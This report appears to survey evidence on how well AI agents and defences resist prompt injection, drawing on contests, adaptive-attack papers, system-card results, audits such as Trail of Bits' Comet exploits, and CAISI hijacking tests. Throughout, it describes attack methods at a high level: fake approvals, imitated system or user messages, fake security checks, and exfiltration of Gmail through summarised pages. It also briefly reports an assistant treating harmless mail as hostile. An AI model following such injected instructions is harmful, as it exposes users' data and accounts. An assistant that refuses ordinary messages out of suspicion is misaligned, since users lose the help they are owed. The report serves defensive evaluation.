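Success rates varied more between models than between attack strategies. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, such as false error messages, claims of urgency and text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Imitating the model's reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%, and emotional manipulation least often, at 1.6%. The success rate against the most vulnerable model was 17 times the rate against the most resistant one.

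### Smaller contests

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, an earlier contest, challenged participants to inject instructions into an email assistant that had several levels of protection. Microsoft later published the attempts for other researchers to study. The contest tested defences, whereas Gray Swan's contests mainly compared models.

The AgentBeats Security Arena, run by the computing company Lambda and a research centre at UC Berkeley, removed differences between models by running every agent on the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that 22 teams each built one agent to attack and another to defend. The attacking agent could see the whole history of a battle and adapt in every round, while the defending agent had no memory of earlier rounds. A program counted an attack as successful only when the harmful result,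 such as an order for 50 times the proper quantity, appeared in a specific field of the defender's output.

The teams practised on ten public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 21 that they had kept back. Between the two rankings, one team fell at least 13 places and another rose at least 13. The team that fell had built an attacker that identified the scenario and chose a specialised attack for it, while the team that rose had used general methods regardless of the scenario. A defence tuned to a public benchmark could fail on new scenarios for the same reason, so a vendor's result on scenarios it has never seen is better evidence than its result on public ones.

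Lambda found that 664 of the 1,433 winning attacks (46%) followed four patterns of persuasion, which together worked in 14 of the 21 scenarios. In one pattern, attackers falsely claimed that someone had already approved the harmful action. This fooled both an agent that reviewed expenses and one that reordered industrial supplies. The remaining attacks fell into six groups, each concentrated in a single scenario. The results don't show how often attacks succeed in general, because the organisers kept only scenarios in which strong agents did clearly better than weak ones.

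By contrast, Fernando Irarrázaval reported that nobody had succeeded in a contest he began in February 2026. He gave his AI assistant, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw and the model Claude Opus 4.6, an email address and a file of secrets, and invited the public to extract the secrets. The assistant's only special protection was a short set of instructions. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reported in June that more than 2,000 people had sent over 6,000 emails. At the 0.5% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.5 in the Arena, about 30 of the 6,000 would have worked.

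This result does not establish a success rate of zero for Opus 4.6. At first the assistant processed emails in batches, and crude attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat everything after them as suspicious. Irarrázaval later had it process each email separately. After about 500 emails, the assistant had also written in its memory that it was probably the subject of a security exercise. A real attacker's email would arrive among ordinary messages, with no such warning.

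The attackers also got far less feedback than those in the Arena. According to the rules on the contest's website, hackmyclaw (2026), failed attempts would get no reply, so participants could not see how the assistant had responded and adjust. In his earlier account, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), Irarrázaval says that most people made a single attempt, and that someone patient enough for 20 exchanges would be more dangerous. He also had to restart the assistant several times because it had begun to skip emails.

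The assistant had also begun to treat harmless messages as suspicious. When someone sent a screenshot about the contest's popularity, it warned that congratulations could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. Treating everyone as an attacker protects an assistant's secrets but leaves it of little use for handling mail.

Willison (2026) took the contest result as a sign that the labs' training makes injection much harder. He still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, since 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. Both conclusions seem right, because the contest is decent evidence that casual attackers will struggle against a strong model but very little evidence about skilled attackers.

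### Thousands of successes, but how many different attacks?

Many successful attacks may rely on only a few ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from three universities, in Canada, China and Sweden, ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B in 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

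The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's. They tested both copies with three new kinds of attack on 40 tasks that simple attacks had already broken. In the worst case, attackers broke 19 of the 40 tasks with the copy trained on the larger collection of attacks, and 11 with the copy trained on the smaller one. The difference could be chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested.

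The researchers' explanation is that a tool which finds a working trick tends to reuse it with different wording. Both tools check for variety, but they compare words rather than methods. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could pass this check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, instead rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes the same problem in automated jailbreaks. Its training method, which rewards varied strategies, found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the best alternative.

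Competitors also reuse attacks that work, and the prizes encourage it. The 2025 challenge paid partly for the number of breaks, so participants with a good template had an incentive to try it on every model and scenario. In the Arena, the organisers removed only exact duplicates within each model and scenario pair, so an attack that differed by one character counted as new. The 8,648 successes therefore can't be counted as 8,648 separate weaknesses.

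Successes against each model in the Arena grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, and Dziemian's article concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. But participants could have kept the count rising by reusing known attacks on new targets, so the steady growth doesn't necessarily show that they kept finding new attacks. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the count rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely.

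Near-copies have some value in a test. Lambda found that about 9% of its winning attacks had an almost identical version that failed, sometimes with only one word changed. A tester who tried each trick once would miss many of the versions that work. Testers can use near-copies to measure how reliably a model resists a known trick, and varied attacks to measure how many tricks it can resist. A success rate alone does not separate the two, so *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the variety of attacks alongside it.

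The number of scenarios broken is less sensitive to repetition than the number of successful attacks, since a hundred copies of an attack can break a scenario only once. For Opus 4.5, the 13 of 37 scenarios broken is therefore more informative than the count of successes. But the number of scenarios broken can also hide how many different methods worked. In one AgentBeats scenario, where the agent sorted email, attackers succeeded with three different methods, and a developer who blocked one would have left the other two open. Counting methods directly would require agreement on what makes two methods different. *AutoPI* (2026) measures how much of a fixed catalogue of techniques its attacks cover, but notes that the categories in existing lists, including one from the US standards agency NIST, overlap.

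## What happens when researchers build attacks for one particular defence?

Researchers who design an attack around a particular defence usually break it, even when it stopped nearly every attack in its makers' own tests. An adaptive attacker keeps revising the attack on one target until it works or the budget runs out, whereas competitors in the open contests could move on to another model when one proved hard.

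### How an adaptive attack works

The attacker proposes a batch of attacks, scores the target's response to each, uses the most promising ones to write the next batch, and repeats the process. Scoring is the hardest step to get right. When every attempt fails, a yes-or-no score gives the attacker no way to rank them, so researchers usually add a measure of partial progress, such as a second model's rating of how close each attempt came.

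Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe four ways of running this loop. Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to a text would make the harmful response more likely. They require full access to the model, and Nasr and colleagues still consider them unreliable for attacking language models. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for high scores. In model-guided search, the attacking model receives earlier attempts with their scores and a request for better ones, but isn't trained further. People can also run the loop by hand.

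Later work has mostly tried to give the attacker better feedback. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a program that diagnoses how each attempt failed and passes the diagnosis to the model that writes the next one. The method beat both fixed attacks and earlier adaptive ones on two benchmarks and four target models.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used these methods on 12 defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten target prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks.

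| Defence | How it works | Target | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Injection | Search: 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | Injection | Search: 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, itself found by optimisation | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning: 98%; gradients: 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning: 100% |
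| StruQ | Trains the model against known attacks | Injection | Reinforcement learning: every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | Injection | Search: 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier that looks for injections | Injection | Search: 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier that looks for injections | Injection | Search: 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial classifier | Injection | Search: 90% |
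| PIGuard | Classifier that looks for injections | Injection | Search: 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Injection | Reinforcement learning: bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice, once without the user's request, and compares its actions | Injection | Search: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The tests of Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four classifiers used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, and the tests of MELON used Llama 3.3 70B. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly kept to each defence's original test, and some tests were easier for the attacker. Against StruQ, for instance, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase.

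Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent encounters injected text while doing office tasks in a simulated workplace. The search attack could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario, but it rarely needed that many. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence.

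The search attack succeeded in every scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 99% of scenarios with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting gave almost no protection. With PIGuard, the attack's success rate was 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one. These rates are lower than the paper's headline figure of over 90% for most defences, which fits the Gemini and Llama results better. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini too.

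The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked models with and without defences. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search attack was run once. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search attack did.

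The contest also produced some evidence for the defences, which the paper does not discuss at length. In the one scenario used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro (with thinking on) succeeded without the defence and 0.4% succeeded with it. But in the Spotlighting scenario, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% without the defence to 43.7% with it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much. More probably, different people attempted the two versions, or the same people had improved by the time they reached the second. Differences of this size are therefore weak evidence, although MELON's is large enough to take seriously.

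Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences. In CaMeL and similar designs, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside content, so injected text cannot add a step to the plan. The attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, such an agent cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. *AutoPI*, a November 2026 study from the University of Southern California, retested successful injections against three other defences that impose rules from outside the model. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections still worked. The attacker did not adapt to these defences, so the true rates are probably higher. The defences also lowered the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

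Some developers now run adaptive tests on their own defences, but the effort behind these tests varies widely. *SIEVE* (2025) is a defence that scores the agent's proposed actions. Its developers gave an attacking model the scoring policy and the blocking threshold, and the model rewrote each attack once. The success rate rose only from 5.94% to 7.5%, which the developers describe as limited degradation. However, the model had no feedback on whether its rewrite had worked and no chance to try again. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, even the weakest targets typically took more than ten queries to break.

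### Two versions of the same attacker

The cleanest recent comparison is in a vendor's own report, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. It gives results from two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the older version on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts in each scenario. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on a more diverse set of attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with thinking on. The safeguards are classifiers that inspect what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it.

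| Model | Older Shade, no safeguards | Stronger Shade, no safeguards | Older Shade, safeguards on | Stronger Shade, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |

The success rate against Opus 5 rose 34-fold with the same model and scenarios. The safeguards remained fairly effective in relative terms, cutting the rate by 85% against the older attacker and by 80% against the stronger one. But 18.21% of 200 attempts is about 36 successes per scenario on average, and with the safeguards on, the stronger attacker broke all 40 scenarios at least once, compared with 11 for the older attacker.

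A weak attacker can also put models in the wrong order. Without safeguards, Opus 5 was the second most resistant of the four models against the older Shade and the least resistant against the stronger one. (The gaps between models are not purely differences in resistance, because an older fallback model answered some of the requests. This probably also explains why the older attacker's 2.68% is higher than the 0.56% in Opus 5's own system card.)

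Anthropic replies that the stronger attacker, which had practised on the test scenarios, reflects a "highly permissive threat model" and not the conditions the company expects in the real world. It still considers the result a useful stress test and plans to make the stronger version of Shade its main coding benchmark.

This is a good reason not to read 90.93% as the chance that a real attack on Opus 5 will succeed, but it doesn't make the lower figure more reliable. Gray Swan trained the older Shade on the same 40 scenarios and gave it the same 200 attempts, and that test still produced only 2.68%, so the difference came from the quality of the attacker. A reader who had taken the older result as a cautious upper limit, because real attackers have fewer advantages, would have badly underestimated what a better attacker could do with the same advantages.

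The stronger version of Shade trained for longer on 40 scenarios, so it may also have learned attacks that work only on those scenarios. Gray Swan could check this by running it on scenarios that weren't used in training, but the card includes no such test. The card also includes no results from a stronger attacker for graphical interfaces, where Shade succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.07% against Fable 5.1. Those rates may be low because the models are very resistant in that setting, or because nobody has yet trained a better attacker for it.

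The same card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and its own results support this. On the coding scenarios in Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, an attacker had a 0.3% chance of beating Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. The stronger Shade succeeded in more than half of its single attempts on Fable 5.1. The two tests used different scenarios, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

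Other vendors have also begun to use Shade. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a Shade test among the outside checks on the company's first open-weight model. An attacker that learned its methods on Claude may do worse against another company's model, so a lower attack success rate would not show that the other model is safer.

### Academic tests of agents in 2026

University researchers have usually had smaller budgets than Gray Swan, but some have tested agents in more realistic conditions. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed the agent software OpenClaw on a real server and connected it to working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 attacks against each of five models. Each attack was designed to make the agent do one of five things, such as forwarding a summary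 of private mail, switching off the firewall or sending cryptocurrency to a stranger. A language model judged the outcome, and the researchers also checked for real effects, such as a sent email or a recorded payment.

The overall success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, but they include attacks that succeeded because of a flaw in OpenClaw itself. All 15 attacks through group chats worked on every model. Zhao and colleagues inspected the software and found that it labelled group members' messages as coming from the user, so the model had little basis for distinguishing a stranger's request from the user's. Excluding these 15 attacks gives a much better measure of how well the models themselves resist attack.

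| Model | All 169 attacks | The 154 attacks outside group chats | Email only (50 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 1.9% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 8.4% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 20.1% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 20.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 22.7% | 12% |

The highest overall rate is less than three times the lowest, but about 12 times the lowest when group chats are excluded. The second comparison would be more useful to a company choosing a model, though one that had already connected OpenClaw to a group chat would mainly want the labelling fixed. Among the other channels, attacks through a local file succeeded half the time against GLM-5 and never against Opus 4.6. Attacks through a code repository nearly always worked, but there were only four of them. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, also records the channel through which each injection reached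 the agent, so testers can see which kinds of content the agent trusts too much.

LivePI is a static benchmark. The researchers wrote the attacks from 12 templates and did not revise them when a model resisted, so the low rate for Opus 4.6 shows little beyond resistance to those templates. Zhao and colleagues also built a defence that screens incoming text and checks each tool call against a set of rules. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero and interrupted only 1% of tool calls in ordinary work. But they designed the rules for the attacks in LivePI, and they warn against treating the result as evidence of general protection. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also initially shown success rates near zero on a fixed set of attacks.

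*AutoPI* is the more demanding test because it compares four adaptive attackers. It ran them on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a current commercial model. On Qwen, AgentDojo's own fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios. With equal computing budgets, the best adaptive attacker succeeded in 84.1%. On Haiku 5.5, the fixed attack succeeded in four of 97 scenarios, and no adaptive attacker succeeded in more than six (6.2%), even though some had over 500 attempts at each scenario.

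This is the best academic evidence so far that a vendor's training can hold up against an adaptive attacker, and it came from outside the company. But the attackers were limited. AutoPI wrote its attacks with Qwen3.6-35B itself, which is much less capable than the latest commercial models. A stronger attacker might succeed, since Opus 5 also looked resistant until Gray Swan trained a better one. The researchers also could not afford to test stronger targets such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.

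*AutoPI* cites a Google result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use a single family of techniques. An attacker limited to one family should do no better than an unrestricted one that searches thoroughly, so the general attacker evidently missed many attacks available to it.

Such studies often leave it unclear whether a result comes from the model, the attacker, the channel or the task. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, addresses this with an adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) varied the attack method. It adapted a gradient attack and a model-guided attack to AgentDojo and applied them to 80 pairs of user task and attacker's goal, on two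 small open models and GPT-5.

### Does a determined attacker's success refute a claim about ordinary ones?

Vendors can reply to most of these results as Anthropic does, by saying that their claims concern attackers who know less and get fewer attempts. That reply is logically sound, because a defence that fails against a patient expert may still stop nearly everything that reaches an ordinary mailbox, if most of what arrives is crude. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They say classifiers are easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past every classifier they tried. MELON may be an example of a defence that is useful but beatable. It seems to have stopped most of the contest's submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it failed in 89% of scenarios when the search attack had time to work on the same model.

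Ordinary attackers can reuse attacks that took skill to find, as the templates in the open competitions showed. Finding an attack is also beginning to take little computing time. *AutoPI* reports 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt against Qwen, so 529 attempts take about five minutes on one graphics processor. Attacking a commercial model costs more because the attacker must pay for access, but a single criminal could afford the numbers of queries that Nasr and colleagues report.

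Anthropic argues that real attackers don't know the target's setup. That argument is strong for an agent that a company has built for itself, with its own tools and instructions, but much weaker for a product that millions of people use with default settings. An attacker can subscribe to the product, practise on a private account and send the victim only the finished attack, so the victim sees no failed attempts. The vendor might notice the practice if it looks for it.

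Fixed tests are still useful. They are cheap to run and repeatable, and they subject every model to the same attacks, so they are good for finding out whether an update has made a model worse. LivePI's fixed attacks exposed the group chat flaw. But a vendor that relies on a fixed test for a claim about ordinary attackers needs some reason to think that the test's attacks resemble what those attackers send now and what they will send after reading the latest research. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly concluded from its own experiments that "evaluations need to be adaptive".

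Adaptive tests have the opposite weakness, because the success rate depends on which advantages the tester chose to give the attacker. *AutoPI* states that its figures neither estimate the risk in the wild nor set a limit on what other attackers could achieve. A failed attack also doesn't prove that a defence is sound, since the next attacker may be better. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the strongest evidence an evaluation can provide for a defence is that testers tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

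These results refute the claim that any of the 12 defences reliably prevents the attacks it was built to stop. A vendor's report that no attack in a particular set succeeded can still be true, and so can its belief that ordinary attackers will usually fail. But if that belief rests on a low success rate against fixed attacks, the vendor has lost most of its evidence for it. Better evidence would come from measuring which attacks users actually receive and how often they succeed, which none of these studies did.

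## What have hired auditors and government institutes found?

Hired auditors and government institutes can sometimes test what academics and competition entrants cannot, such as a product before its launch or a model without its usual safeguards. They have found serious weaknesses this way, but they have published few figures that a buyer could compare with a vendor's own.

In an audit, a vendor hires a security firm for a fixed period, and the two agree which parts of the product the firm will test. The auditors can usually see design documents and question the engineers, so they don't have to guess where the weak points are. The vendor normally gets time to fix the problems before publication, and the contract often gives it a say over what is published. A competition has many more attackers, who know less about the design, and its organisers count every attempt.

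An audit can uncover a serious weakness, but it is a poor way to estimate how often attacks succeed. Published audits are probably also more favorable than audits overall, since a vendor can often keep an embarrassing report private.

### The Comet audit

Trail of Bits audited the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser in April 2025, before the launch, and published its account in February 2026. The assistant sits in a sidebar, where it can read the open page and the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would.

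The auditors started with a threat model that divided the product into two zones: the user's machine, which holds cookies, browser profiles and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which run the chat and agent sessions. They found that the assistant's tools for fetching a web address, controlling the browser and searching the history all move data between the zones. An attacker who could steer these tools could take data from sites where the user was already logged in, and the auditors chose Gmail to demonstrate this.

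They built five exploits. In each one, the user asks the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controls, and the user's emails end up on the attacker's server. The exploits combined four techniques:

- instructions that pose as guidance on how to summarise the page
- fake security checks
- text that imitates instructions from the system
- text that imitates a message from the user

In the exploit that impersonated the user, one page gave the assistant false permission to share private information with the attacker's site, and a second page used that permission.

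One exploit worked only because the auditors had made typing errors in a fake system warning. The assistant followed the misspelled warning but identified it as fraudulent when they corrected the spelling, so a test using only the corrected version would have missed the exploit.

Trail of Bits does not report how many attacks it tried or how often each exploit worked, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from the audit.

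The auditors made five recommendations for anyone building such products:

1. Map the boundaries of trust and the flows of data before deployment.
2. Treat system instructions, the user's input and outside content as separate levels of trust.
3. Test regularly against a library of injection techniques.
4. Give the agent only the permissions it needs.
5. Validate and monitor what goes into the model, as with any other untrusted input.

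The second recommendation is the hardest to carry out because language models have no separate channel for data. Limiting permissions doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it conflicts with the main use of a browser assistant, which is to act on sites where the user is logged in.

The public account gives little detail about what Perplexity changed. Kyle Polley, the company's security lead, says the auditors helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits does not list the fixes and refers readers to a blog post and a research paper from Perplexity.

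The fixes did not make Comet safe from this kind of attack. In August 2025, four months after the audit, Brave disclosed the vulnerability Chaikin and Kaul Sahib had found, and other security researchers reported more by October, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Brave's demonstration also began with a request to summarise a page and reached the user's Gmail. Polley's statement may still be true of the five exploits the auditors built, but fixing particular exploits is much easier than preventing every attack that uses a hostile page to reach a logged-in account.

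### The US hijacking test of January 2025

CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions. Its first published test, from January 2025, targeted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model many generations old. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still better than that of many later tests.

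CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AgentDojo benchmark. The researchers chose this model because it had been among the most resistant on that benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

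The testers developed the new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and measured the 81% success rate on tasks they had held back. This rules out the possibility that the new attacks worked only on the tasks used to develop them.

The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. This weakens the argument that real attackers will struggle because they don't know the target's setup. The testers did know which model they were attacking, but a real attacker can often find out or guess.

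In a separate experiment, CAISI tested attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom for them. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. Within 25 attempts, the average success rate rose to 80%, well below the nearly 100% expected if each attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success.

The average also hid large differences between the five tasks. Attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which would let an attacker do almost anything on the machine. Mass theft of files succeeded less often but would do far more harm than a stray email. A vendor that reports a single rate across several tasks could lower it by adding harmful actions that its model nearly always refuses.

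CAISI also fixed bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios, added new harmful tasks and published the improved version. Scores from before and after the repairs may therefore not be comparable. The test is now part of Inspect Evals, a public collection built on the UK institute's Inspect software, so anyone can run it. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* credits the extension to the joint exercise between the two institutes. The UK institute's other work on injection testing includes the Gray Swan competitions.

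### DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

CAISI's later evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it published results for three models from China's DeepSeek and four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

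The announcement gives a ratio of 12 but not the rates behind it, which could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. That difference would matter a great deal to a company. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, in the evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading US model in none, but V3.1 is not the model in the headline comparison. The announcement does give rates for jailbreaks. R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common technique, compared with 8% for the US models.

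CAISI has not included hijacking in every evaluation. Its December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability and censorship, and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures how well the model can attack other systems, not how well it resists attack.

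CAISI tested agent hijacking again in July 2026 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared the model with others including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Z.ai, a Chinese company, had published no agent security results, so there was no vendor claim to check. CAISI ran two tests using HijackEval, a private benchmark in which the agent works with simulated emails, calendars and documents.

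| | Public attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | 31 attacks found online | An automated system that searches for attacks on each model |
| Coverage | Four harmful tasks, each through email, calendar events and documents | One harmful task through one channel |
| Method | Choose the attack that works best on each model, using separate practice scenarios, then measure it on new ones | Record the best attack so far after each new candidate, over five independent runs |
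| Result for GLM-5.2 | No successful hijackings | Withstood more candidates than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models |

The first test used the best of 31 attacks against each model, which makes it harder than averaging over all 31 and closer to what a real attacker would do. GLM-5.2 still got a perfect score, so no US model could have done better on this test. Only the adaptive test showed a difference between GLM-5.2 and the US models. It covered a single combination of task and channel, which is little basis for a ranking, and CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. CAISI gives the rates only in charts.

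### Objections to the comparisons

The US models had an advantage in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI tested them through cloud services with the developers' safeguards on, as the public gets them, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers and added no safeguards.

CAISI's reason is that a company hosting an open-weight model itself would get it in that state. This is fair for a buyer choosing between running GLM-5.2 in-house and paying for Claude, but less so for someone who would use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service. CAISI cautions that tests of the Chinese companies' services might give different results, especially on security.

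For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these safeguards switched off. Running the hijacking test on the same versions would probably have shown how much of the resistance came from the safeguards rather than the models themselves. The safeguards' effect may be small, because filters for dangerous biology or hacking requests won't necessarily detect an injected instruction to forward an email.

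The choice of US models matters at least as much, because the size of the gap between US and Chinese models, and sometimes its direction, depends on which companies' models are compared. In both evaluations, the American models that CAISI names come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have generally done well in outside tests. In other tests, some Chinese models did better than American ones. Kimi K2 resisted attacks better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and Kimi K2.5 did better than both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in LivePI.

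Others object to the politics. The government's AI Action Plan, whose stated aims include advancing American leadership in AI, directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who makes open models, accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he stresses that the evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models.

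That complaint about the framing is reasonable, since a model that strangers can easily manipulate is different from a model built to spy. But it doesn't change the hijacking result. If an agent emails a company's passwords to a criminal, the company is harmed whether or not the developer intended it. The GLM-5.2 assessment is also some evidence against a simple bias against Chinese models, because CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, which is Chinese, got a perfect score on the public attacks and ranked it above the other open-weight models.

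A bigger limitation for anyone checking an American vendor's claim is that these evaluations use American models mainly for comparison. In its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI did compare the vendor's capability figures with its own. DeepSeek's results put the model level with US models about two months old, while CAISI's tests, which included non-public benchmarks, put it level with one about eight months old. A similar evaluation for prompt injection could compare Anthropic's or OpenAI's published rate with a government rate for the same model and settings. That would be more useful to their customers than another ratio between countries.

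### One product, tested again

None of this work is a public audit of one product, repeated over time. The Comet audit examined a real product, but only once and before launch. Polley says the auditors' framework now informs Perplexity's own continuing tests. CAISI's hijacking tests put models in simulated workspaces that lack the connectors, permissions and confirmation requests of real products. CAISI has also moved from AgentDojo to HijackEval, so its 2025 and 2026 results don't form a series. Keeping HijackEval private stops vendors from tuning their models to it but also stops outsiders from repeating the test.

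In a repeated audit, the same testers would return after major updates with the same scope and roughly the same amount of time. They would rerun the old exploits to see whether the fixes had lasted, then search for new exploits. The January 2025 test shows why the search is necessary, because the testers would have reported 11% if they had used only the old attacks.

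## What did outsiders find in ChatGPT's agents, connectors and Atlas browser?

Since June 2025, a series of outside researchers has attacked ChatGPT and reported the results to OpenAI, though no team returns to audit it after each update. Most of the researchers found a way to steal a user's data or take over an agent. OpenAI fixed several of the weaknesses, but researchers later got around at least one fix.

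### What OpenAI said at launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent combined a research tool, a remote browser, a terminal and connectors to services such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Process Excellence Network, a trade site, reported that OpenAI had trained the agent to resist injections, monitored it for attacks and required users to confirm consequential actions. OpenAI said the new tools and larger audience still raised the overall risk. Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT agent Bringing Agentic Capabilities to the Masses* adds that users had to supervise some tasks, such as sending email, in a "Watch Mode", and that OpenAI trained the model to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

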